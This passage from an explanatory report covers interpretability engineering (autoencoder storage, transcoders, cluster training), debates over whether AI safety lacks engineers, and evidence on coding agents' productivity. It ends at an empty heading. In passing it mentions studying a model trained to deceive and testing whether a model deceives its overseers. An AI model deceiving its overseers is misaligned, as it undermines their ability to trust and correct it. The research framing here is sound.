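Two papers from November 2026 show how to reduce the storage problem. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) asked how many different activations an autoencoder needs if training can reuse them. An autoencoder can't learn a feature that never appears in its data, however many times training repeats that data. If tokens were independent and a feature appeared on average once per million tokens, a sample of a million tokens would miss it 37% of the time, and a sample of 10 million would almost never miss it.

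In their experiments, as this suggests, reconstruction quality rose quickly as they stored more activations and then leveled off. For an autoencoder with 16,000 features trained on 1.28 billion tokens, reusing 20 million stored tokens worked nearly as well as using fresh ones throughout. For the model they studied, that cuts storage from about 10.5 terabytes to 160 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number. The amount they had to store roughly doubled with each doubling of the number of features, so the method helps most with small autoencoders. They tested up to 128,000 features, far fewer than Anthropic's 34 million.

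Engineers can also store each number less precisely. Draye and colleagues cut one collection from about 20 terabytes to around 4 this way, though the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to test whether such changes affect the features that training finds. He trained one autoencoder on precise activations and another on altered ones, then counted how many of the original features reappeared.

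| Change between the two training runs | Features that reappeared |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One value in a million, by the smallest possible step | 70.5% |
| 2 bytes per number instead of 4 | 60.6% |
| Half a byte per number, after rescaling each channel | 38.0% |
| A new random seed, with the same data | 23.0% |
| Half a byte per number, without rescaling | 15.6% |

A channel here is one position in the list of activations. A few channels have much larger values than the rest, so without rescaling, they take up most of the available precision.

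The results in the table are a problem for interpretability as well as for storage. Most features did not reappear when Yeung changed only the random seed, so a finding about one feature may not hold in a second run. Longer training raised the share that reappeared from 23.0% to 42.3%, and many of the missing features had shifted slightly rather than disappeared. Engineers would naturally monitor reconstruction error, but it was nearly the same for formats that kept about 61% and 38% of the features.

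Yeung therefore ran a few checks after every change to his pipeline. One compared a set of activations with itself, which should give a perfect match. Another shifted the data by one token on purpose, to confirm that the test would catch that mistake.

### From features to circuits

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced part of the calculation in each layer with a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what the layers do to the activations, and a feature in one layer can contribute to all the later ones. They could then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing a particular output. When a model completed the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" with the acronym NDAG, the graph had three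 main paths, one from each of the words that supply the letters D, A and G.

These graphs can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software removes the least important parts, typically cutting features and other nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the explanation. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain, so the team built an interactive page for following one path at a time. To interpret a feature, a researcher also needs to see the passages that activate it most. Draye and colleagues find these passages for all features in a single pass through the text, then have a language model draft a description of each feature.

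Cross-layer transcoders are very large. Draye and colleagues trained them for a 16-layer model with roughly one billion weights. Their transcoders have about 20 billion weights, because they have 65,536 features per layer and a separate set of outgoing weights for each pair of layers they connect. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reduced training time in *Gemma Scope 2* by starting from autoencoders they had already trained on single layers. They also reused training code that colleagues had written for the first *Gemma Scope*.

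It isn't clear that the results justify the effort. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a transcoder can represent a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gives the right output but the wrong explanation. The evidence comes mainly from a toy model, with preliminary signs of the same problem in real models. Ameisen and colleagues guard against such errors by altering features and checking whether the model responds as the graph predicts, which it usually does. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still trains them for others to use.

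### Moving from one GPU to a cluster

Training usually needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight itself, its latest correction and two running averages. The transcoder with 20 billion weights therefore needs about 326 gigabytes, but each GPU that Draye and colleagues used has only 80 gigabytes.

The simplest way to use several GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a full copy of the network and processes different data, and the GPUs then average their corrections. This doesn't work when one copy is too big for a GPU. Draye and colleagues instead gave each GPU an eighth of the features, or about 41 gigabytes. All eight process the same data and add up their partial results.

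Dividing the features also reduces traffic between the GPUs. With data parallelism, they would exchange corrections for all 20 billion weights at every step, about 41 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight. With divided features, they exchange only the rebuilt outputs, about 0.27 gigabytes for a batch of 4,096 tokens. For small autoencoders, splitting the data can be the better choice. In *Gemma Scope*, copying data onto the chips took longer than the calculation itself, so the team split the data among them.

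Disks can also be too slow. Autoencoders are shallow and finish each step quickly, so training one on a medium-sized model required reading more than a gigabyte per second. The *Gemma Scope* team often trained many at once on the same activations, so it built servers that read the data once and passed it to all of them. Each training job kept track of the batches it had processed, so a job that crashed could catch up later. The drawback was that different autoencoders might train on different data, or on the same data in a different order, which makes them harder to compare. The team thought the speedup was well worth this drawback.

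Hardware faults become routine as the number of machines grows. If a machine breaks once every 1,000 days on average, a job on one machine will probably never notice, but a job that needs 1,000 machines will stop about once a day. Engineers then have to decide how often to save. If saving a checkpoint takes time *C*, the job saves every *T*, and a fault occurs every *M* on average, the share of time lost is roughly:

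*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work lost in a crash, on average half an interval. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*CM*). With two minutes per save and one fault a day, the job should save about every 76 minutes, and it loses about 5% of its time. The formula leaves out the time needed to notice the fault, replace the machine and restart. Engineers try to automate these steps so that a job that crashes at 2 a.m. doesn't sit idle until morning.

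### What small groups can avoid

A group that studies small models can skip most of this engineering. Fully training a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 128 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes per weight, too much for one 80-gigabyte GPU. A common alternative, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The frozen weights need about 16 gigabytes, so the experiment fits on one GPU.

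Interpretability work can need similarly little compute. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) trained three networks for each of a model's 18 layers, each taking about three hours on four chips. The 54 runs would take just under a week if done one after another. The text-detector project needed only 185 GPU-hours, partly because it trained the autoencoders for all layers of a model at once, which avoided rerunning the model for each layer.

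Groups can also use what others have already trained. McDougall and colleagues released autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open tool that draws attribution graphs using ready-made transcoders. It runs on either of two open-source libraries, TransformerLens or NNsight, and its main tutorial works on a free online GPU. Researchers without a GPU can make the graphs in a browser on Neuronpedia, a website that runs the models on its own machines. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists a library for training new transcoders, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, that is designed for groups with few GPUs.

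Ready-made tools limit a group to the models that someone has prepared. For example, if a team wants to study the internals of a model it has trained to deceive, the public autoencoders may miss whatever the training added, and the team would have to collect activations and train its own autoencoders. Results from small models also may not hold for large ones. Even Kutasov and colleagues, who work at a frontier lab, ran their experiments mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale.

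## Are engineers what AI safety is shortest of?

Since 2021, recruiters and career advisers have told engineers that AI safety is short of them. This was probably true of Anthropic at the time. More recently, employers have complained more about a lack of experienced people who can supervise others, and some people who train newcomers think the largest shortage is of generalists. The frontier labs still advertise for many engineers, so the answer depends on the employer, the kind of engineer and what "short of" means.

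### Where the claim comes from

In November 2021, Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published an appeal for other engineers to apply. He wrote that Anthropic also wanted more researchers and operations staff, but that a lack of excellent engineers was limiting its safety work. People at several other safety organizations had told him the same about their own work.

Jones traced the shortage to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. It was capable enough that its faults might also appear in more dangerous future systems, which made experiments on it worthwhile. The software for these experiments had hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had learned to handle projects of that size, because they had little reason to until about 18 months before Jones wrote.

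He also thought many engineers misunderstood the job. They imagined researchers writing rough prototypes and leaving engineers to clean them up, but in the new kind of research even the prototype needed serious engineering. Because of this misunderstanding, they applied for research jobs, where employers judged them on skills that weren't their best.

Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah described similar needs the same year in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Anthropic then had 17 employees. Its most urgent vacancies were for an engineer to keep its computing cluster running, another to make large models run efficiently on it, and a security specialist. None was for a machine learning researcher. Researchers were maintaining the cluster themselves, and Olah thought each hour a specialist worked would save them far more than an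 hour.

The claim reached a wider audience through *Software engineering*, Benjamin Hilton's February 2022 career review for 80,000 Hours. He reported a shortage of software engineers in cutting-edge safety research, and the experts he spoke to expected engineering to remain a key bottleneck for many years. Hilton thanked Jones for his help, along with Tom Conerly, who later worked on Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*. His review therefore partly repeats what Anthropic's engineers already believed and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

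One reader told Jones that the claim surprised him, because most people he met at meetups for effective altruism, a movement from which AI safety has recruited many people, seemed to be software engineers. Jones replied that many engineers did not know about the jobs or lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems, and that Anthropic wanted "very, very good" ones. Around the same time, Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, received 500 applications for 30 places on a machine learning course and turned away many people it considered promising and competent.

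### Three meanings of "scarce"

Jones and his reader meant different things by scarcity. Engineers can be called scarce when few people do the work, when employers struggle to fill the jobs, or when one more engineer would add a lot to what an organization achieves. None of these implies the others; a field with only three tax lawyers, for example, may have no use for a fourth.

Jobs can be hard to fill even when many people want them. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, published by the careers organization 80,000 Hours in 2018, notes that a typical hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire as usual might accept 3% to 30%, which still means rejecting most applicants. Employers usually have trouble hiring because they want an unusual combination of skills, so a reported shortage may mean that most people can't easily help.

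Some of the difficulty comes from the employer's own conditions. In 2021 Anthropic expected its engineers to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco, and Jones admitted that it lost some good people as a result. Higher pay can help, but it is expensive if the employer has to raise existing salaries to match. If a team pays ten people $100,000 each and has to offer $110,000 to attract an eleventh, paying everyone the new salary raises the payroll from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the new hire costs $210,000.

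The value of hiring one more person is also easy to confuse with the value of existing staff. Organizations 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2018 would have paid a lot to keep their recent hires, but this didn't mean hiring was their top priority. A hiring round takes staff time and may fail, while someone who has been there a year already knows the work.

Jones mainly argued that Anthropic could do more safety research if it had more excellent engineers. He also said they were hard to find. He did not say that few engineers were interested, and the applications to Redwood suggest that many were.

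### What employers wanted in 2024

MATS tested a rival claim, that AI safety mainly lacks people to lead research. In the winter and spring of 2024, it interviewed 31 people on condition of anonymity, including senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts. MATS concluded that the claim was partly right, mostly for medium-sized organizations, and that even there, skill at managing people often mattered more than big ideas.

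To describe what employers wanted, MATS sorted people into three types:

- **Connectors** originate research directions by linking theory to experiments. They take years to develop, and inexperienced ones contribute little.
- **Iterators** run experiments quickly, learn from each result and choose the next one. They can be useful early, and many have already proved themselves as fast, productive engineers in industry or academia.
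- **Amplifiers** know enough about the research to take part in it but are best at managing people and projects or at communication. They make everyone else more productive.

Different employers had different priorities.

| Who MATS asked about | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
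| Technical safety organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent researchers (according to their funders) | Iterators | Connectors |

The labs had long lists of experiments they hadn't had time to run. Small organizations usually had a founder with a research plan and needed people to carry it out. As they approached 20 employees, they began to need a manager too.

These results don't settle whether Jones was right, because "Iterator" describes a way of working that many engineers share. Nearly every research job at a lab required very strong programming, and MATS heard that many developers would struggle in a codebase as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. One of the report's authors later described the research engineer's job as close to an Iterator's, though with different technical requirements. The labs' preference for Iterators therefore gives Jones some support,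 at least for engineers who can also run experiments.

A researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the report, writing that managers were the team's most important hire because a lack of management was likely to limit its growth. He also thought that MATS had underrated research engineers and that *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been impossible without them.

MATS's author saw no conflict. He estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and accounts for about half of the team's output, which makes the manager worth 2.5 to 5 ordinary employees. Someone building a new team would therefore look for more Iterators (five to ten) than managers (one or two), but failing to find a manager would do more damage than failing to find an Iterator. The 2.5 to 5 figure assumes that the team can hire those Iterators with the manager but couldn't without.

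### Why supervisors became the main constraint

When MATS Research repeated the exercise in late 2025, employers still preferred Iterators for technical research, but the main obstacle to hiring them was a lack of senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, so organizations with money to hire turned down promising applicants and looked for people who could work almost alone from the start.

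A junior engineer adds to a team's programming capacity but takes up some of its supervisors' time, while a senior engineer may need very little supervision and can also supervise someone else. Jobs adding safety methods to commercial models require senior software engineering skills, but labs fill them largely from their own engineering staff, so an outside engineer may find few openings even where a lab needs more engineering. A few larger organizations had enough supervisors but couldn't grow because internal rules limited the number of employees.

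John Teichman did all the interviews and the analysis himself. MATS Research has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. It trains junior researchers and wants organizations to hire them, so it may notice the lack of supervisors more than employers' other problems.

Job advertisements offer some support from outside these interviews. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected every open job at eight safety organizations from their hiring systems on June 17, 2026. Of the 69 jobs, about 32 had a senior title, such as director or chief of staff. Only about four were open to people early in their careers, meaning the title mentioned something like an internship or the description asked for two years of experience or less.

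That looks different from 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), where junior and mid-career jobs were the most common. Much of the disagreement may come from definitions. Only 11 of the 69 jobs in the snapshot stated a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four, and 80,000 Hours counts one to four years as junior. A person with four years of software engineering could be an ordinary applicant for many of these jobs, while a new graduate would have trouble finding any. The snapshot covers all kinds of jobs, so it doesn't show whether engineering is more or less open to beginners than the rest.

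### How many of the advertised jobs are for engineers?

The largest set of vacancy data comes from the 80,000 Hours job board. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyzed AI safety and security jobs posted there between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff label each job with the main skills it requires, and a job can have several labels. The last two rows of this table combine or subtract Zurek's figures.

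| Employer | Jobs | Software engineering | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,654 | 20.7% | 43.0% |
| AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) | 645 | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 33.0% | 54.4% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 11.7% | 40.4% |
| Everyone else, including nonprofits, universities and smaller companies | 2,623 | 15.8% | 43.7% |

Across the whole field, employers asked for research skills about twice as often as software engineering, but the AI companies asked for the two about equally often. The AI companies posted 18% of all the jobs but a third of those for software engineers, so an engineer who looks mainly at those companies will overestimate demand elsewhere.

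Even at the AI companies, information security was a more common requirement than software engineering. It appeared in 48.7% of their postings, including about half of their software engineering jobs. This fits Olah's 2021 list, which included a security specialist alongside the two engineers. Many of the remaining engineering jobs combined programming with research. Across all employers, 48% of software engineering jobs were also labeled as research.

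By contrast, only 2.9% of the 349 leadership jobs that Zurek identified had a software engineering label and 8.6% a research label, while 52.4% had a management label. She cautions that many leaders may still need technical knowledge, because the labels cover only the most important skills.

A count of job advertisements measures demand but gives little evidence of shortage. An engineering job that attracts ten excellent applicants in a week counts the same as a management job that stays open for a year. Some advertisements cover several hires, some employers advertise the same job twice, and many senior jobs never appear on a public board. To measure a shortage, one would want to know how long each job stayed open, how many applicants were good enough, and whether the employer raised the salary or gave up. Nobody appears to have published these figures by role.

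### The case for generalists

Engineers were not among the main shortages in two opinion surveys from 2025 and 2026. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked 38 leaders of organizations working on the safety of advanced AI which applicants were hardest to find. The answers that stood out were excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI safety. The published summary gives no counts, and the question covered both policy and technical work, so engineers could still have been the hardest to find for the technical teams in the group.

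In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support people entering AI safety, argued that generalists were one of the field's largest gaps. By generalists they meant program managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff, founders and others who get projects done without doing the research themselves. They based this on two years of running training programs, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

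Their main evidence is the number of qualified applicants for each kind of job. They reported that an advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of people who could do it. A job outside research may attract hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people with the necessary competence, commitment and knowledge of AI safety. They attributed this partly to training. About 20 research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while roughly seven programs for other work would produce around 300.

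Kairos and Constellation think the many experienced managers and administrators outside AI safety can do its finance, legal and human resources work well, but can't fill roles running research programs or choosing which projects to start. They think people in those roles need to know the field to recognize a good opportunity.

This is a claim that certain jobs are hard to fill, and a guess that filling them would help the field use its money and ideas better. Kairos and Constellation avoided claiming that generalists have more impact than researchers. They were also announcing a new training program for generalists, so they had a reason to emphasize the gap. More important for engineers, they compared research jobs with all other jobs, so we can't tell from their figures whether a senior infrastructure engineer is easier to find than a chief of staff.

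Zurek reviewed the published evidence later that month and reached similar conclusions. She found plenty of young researchers entering the field but too few senior ones to mentor them, and reported difficulty hiring for operations, grantmaking and security. Her review had no separate category for software engineers. Its agreement with MATS is weak confirmation because, as she warned, much of her material came from a few people and organizations, especially MATS.

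### What employers can't tell an interviewer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from asking employers what they need, and they answer for their existing organizations. A commenter on the 2024 MATS report compared asking employers how many Connectors they want to asking companies how many chief executives they want. Most companies need only one, but the field might still gain a great deal from people who would start new organizations. The same could be true of engineers who would build tools that nobody has thought to request.

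Employers also know more about their failed searches than about what a successful one would have achieved. A manager can remember that a search for an engineer took eight months, but can much less easily estimate how many good experiments the team would have completed if the engineer had arrived in the first month, or if it had hired a supervisor instead. None of the interview studies measured this.

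Employers also have an incentive to exaggerate. Saying that an organization urgently needs engineers is easy and may attract good applicants, as Jones's appeal was meant to do. Anonymous interviews make it easier for employers to be frank, but outsiders can't check the answers against what those employers later did.

### When does another engineer help?

Suppose a research team has ideas for ten projects, enough senior people to supervise five, and enough engineers for three. Each project needs one unit of all three, so the team can complete only as many projects as its scarcest input allows:

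Projects = min(ideas, supervision, engineers) = min(10, 5, 3) = 3

If every new engineer has the capacity for one project, this is what happens as the team hires:

| New engineers | Projects completed | What holds the team back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Engineers |
| 1 | 4 | Engineers |
| 2 | 5 | Engineers and supervision |
| 3 | 5 | Supervision |

The first two engineers each add a project, but the third adds nothing, however good their code is, because nobody has time to supervise a sixth project.

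With two new engineers, the team would lose a project if one left but wouldn't benefit from adding another. Its manager could truthfully tell one interviewer that the engineers were indispensable and another that the team didn't need any more.

A third engineer would still help if they could run a project without supervision. They would add one unit of supervision as well as one of engineering, and the team could complete six projects. A team in this position gains from a senior engineer but not from a junior one, which is a good reason for the caution that MATS found.

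If the team instead hires a manager who can supervise five more projects, it is short of engineers again, because it has supervision for ten projects but engineers for only five. It could use five more engineers before it ran out of ideas and needed a Connector. Some people MATS interviewed in 2024 asked for this kind of mixture, such as 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

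Real teams are more flexible. Researchers can do some of the engineering, as they did at Anthropic in 2021, and a supervisor can take on a sixth project and give each one less attention. The third engineer might therefore be worth something, but probably less than the first two.

### How much is a 10% improvement worth?

In 2021, Olah made a more specific argument for hiring engineers. Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its cluster, which sometimes broke down unnecessarily. He thought a good infrastructure engineer could quite likely improve the cluster's uptime and reliability by more than 10%, and that a systems engineer could easily help the company use it at least 10% more efficiently. In his view, either improvement would be like giving millions of dollars to an organization that works on safety.

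Suppose the cluster costs $50 million a year and works 80% of the time. Raising that by a tenth, to 88%, provides as much extra computing as another $5 million would have bought. If the lab preferred to do the same amount of computing for less money, it would save slightly less:

$50 million − ($50 million ÷ 1.1) ≈ $4.5 million

That is a large return on one salary, but it depends on the size of the computing budget. If the engineer costs $500,000 a year, a 10% improvement covers that cost only if the organization spends at least $5 million a year on computing. The same improvement would save $50,000 a year at a nonprofit that spends $500,000, and $40 on the $400 training run that Draye and colleagues reported. Olah's argument therefore doesn't justify hiring an engineer at a small group, though there may be other excellent reasons to do so, such as finishing experiments sooner.

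The lab also has to use the extra computing for something worthwhile. If it can supervise only five projects, and those already have all the computing they need, the extra computing may sit idle or go to experiments that nobody has time to analyze. If the $5 million is meant to measure a contribution to safety, the computing also has to go to safety research.

The value of a hire also depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. If another available engineer would have achieved an improvement of 8%, hiring the better one is worth an extra 2%, or $1 million a year. A second engineer will probably find smaller savings, because the first will have fixed the worst problems. Olah estimated the 10% while recruiting for the job and gave no measurements from before and after a hire. The figure was plausible for a young company whose researchers were running the cluster in their spare hours.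 For a cluster that already has a team of specialists, a further 10% from one person would be much more impressive.

### Why both claims can be true

In 2021, Anthropic resembled the team with three engineers. It had experienced researchers, plenty of questions to investigate and a large computing budget, but too few people to build and maintain the software, so another excellent engineer would have helped immediately. By late 2025, many safety organizations resembled the team that had already hired two engineers and was considering a third, because they had more junior applicants than their senior staff could supervise.

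The claims also rest on different comparisons. Jones compared engineers with researchers and operations staff, mostly at one lab. Kairos and Constellation compared generalists with researchers across the whole field. A lab can badly need someone who can keep thousands of GPUs working while a nonprofit has capable engineers but nobody to manage them.

The case that labs need more engineers remains fairly strong. They advertise engineering jobs about as often as research jobs, and the shift toward software engineering that Shah described at Google DeepMind also supports it. The case is weaker for nonprofits and universities, and weaker still for junior engineers. There is little support for the broader claim that engineers are what the whole field lacks most.

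These needs can also change faster than people can retrain. 80,000 Hours' 2018 list of the skills AI safety most needed included machine learning researchers, operations staff and policy specialists, but not software engineers. Three years later Jones put engineers first. The 2018 article also mentions jobs that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier but now had so many good applicants that employers couldn't choose between the best ones. Employers usually describe what they need over the next year or so, while an engineer changing careers has to think about the next five to twenty years. Most of the technical organizations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected their preference for Iterators to fade within two years, as AI took over more of the work of running experiments.

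## What is left for engineers when AI writes most of the code?

Coding agents, which write, run and correct code over many steps with little human help, now do much of the programming that safety teams used to hire people for. They are much less reliable at choosing an experiment or judging whether its result is sound. Engineers still do most of that, along with the coding that agents get wrong. Engineers' value to a team now depends on what limits its research once code is easy to produce.

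### What coding agents can do

METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the agent completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually do at least as well as the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

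A program can check the answers to those tasks. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works well in programming and math, where software can grade each attempt immediately. It is harder to apply when it takes months to learn whether a choice was right. This is a problem for safety teams because designing evaluations is a large part of their work.

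Agents also do less well in a lab's everyday work than in METR's tests. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a November sequel with the same title, OpenAI measured where its agents succeed and fail. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives the main figures. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

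METR's 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, close to OpenAI's 46%, so agents seem to manage tasks about seven to thirteen times as long in METR's tests as in OpenAI's research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a wider gap at an 80% success rate. Extrapolating METR's trend suggests that the best models in September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks at that rate, but from the companies' own data he estimates about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

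Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall from 133 and 177 to 33 and 41. He also discusses the objection that some of the tasks inside the companies may be impossible for anyone. Researchers probably hand over harder tasks as agents improve, too, which would hold down the success rate. Even so, an engineer who gives an agent a three-day task because of METR's chart should expect to step in.

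Agents can do very large projects when they have a working example to copy. In 2026 GitHub moved the program behind its Copilot coding agent from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about 14.5 weeks, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. That engineer led most of the work, with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, according to Engineer's Codex. GitHub could not have spared the resources for a rewrite of this size before agents, writes Toub (2026) in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*.

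People reviewed the code, which arrived in 128 batches of about 6,250 lines each. At 400 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 2,000 hours to read all of it, enough to occupy three or four people for the whole project. GitHub also relied on automated tests, which work well here because the new program's behavior can be checked against the old one's. A team testing whether a model deceives its overseers has no earlier version to compare with.

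### Why research speeds up less than coding

Suppose an experiment takes 100 working days, and 60 of them go to coding. If agents make the coding five times faster, it takes 12 days. The other 40 days stay the same, so the project takes 52 days and is about 1.9 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding is a share *f* of the project and becomes *s* times faster:

Speedup = 1 / [ (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* ] = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/5) ≈ 1.9

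| Coding becomes | Project takes | Whole project becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 70 days | 1.4 times faster |
| 5 times faster | 52 days | 1.9 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 46 days | 2.2 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 40.6 days | 2.5 times faster |

Even instant coding could not make this project more than 2.5 times faster. Once coding is five times faster, doubling its speed again saves only 6 days, while cutting the time for everything else by a quarter saves 10. Agents can also create work. If engineers need 10 extra days to read and correct the agents' code, the project takes 62 days and the speedup falls to 1.6 times.

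The remaining 40 days go to choosing the experiment, waiting for computing power and checking the results. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the computing power and time that large experiments need as likely bottlenecks. A team can't always run small experiments instead, because some methods work only at large scale.

Agents can shorten some of this work too. Forethought lists better experiment design, fewer subtle bugs and faster analysis among the possible gains. OpenAI researchers increasingly use agents to troubleshoot and monitor their training runs, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI.

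The calculation above follows one project from start to finish, but an engineer can work on a second project while the first waits for the cluster. If 15 of the 40 days are spent waiting, the engineer's own work falls from 85 days per project to 37, so the engineer could complete about 2.3 times as many projects a year if the cluster had room for them. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. They also had more computing power, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from agents.

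### What studies of working engineers have found

The best-known study, now mainly of historical interest, is a randomized trial that METR ran with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task, and the developers recorded their time. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

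METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long tasks took in either group.

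METR considers these results unreliable, mostly because many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made recruiting harder. Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

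Leaving out tasks like that can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the eight smaller tasks, METR measures a saving of just 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It also distrusts the times recorded by developers who ran several agents at once, because these developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy.

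*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* gives larger numbers, based on a 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. Staff reported using Claude in 60% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They would otherwise have skipped about 27% of the work they did with Claude. This extra work has some value, but presumably less than the work they would have done anyway.

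All of this comes from employees of a company that sells the tool, and METR's first trial is a good reason to be wary of self-reports. In a METR survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial could both be right, since they covered different people and used different measures, but METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

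Counting code avoids relying on self-reports but raises other problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Epoch AI, a research group, instead had three AI models estimate how long an unaided engineer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent whose code is public. If those estimates are accurate, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days.

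The broadest measurement covers all of Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if it includes other labs' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

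Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's share of the acceleration is a speedup of about 1.7 times. So at Anthropic, an eightfold increase in code has coincided with perhaps 1.7 times as much progress because of AI. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but the Amdahl calculation predicts a large gap. METR was measuring how fast the models improve. A safety team may gain less, because its results are often harder to check.

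### Why senior engineers may gain more

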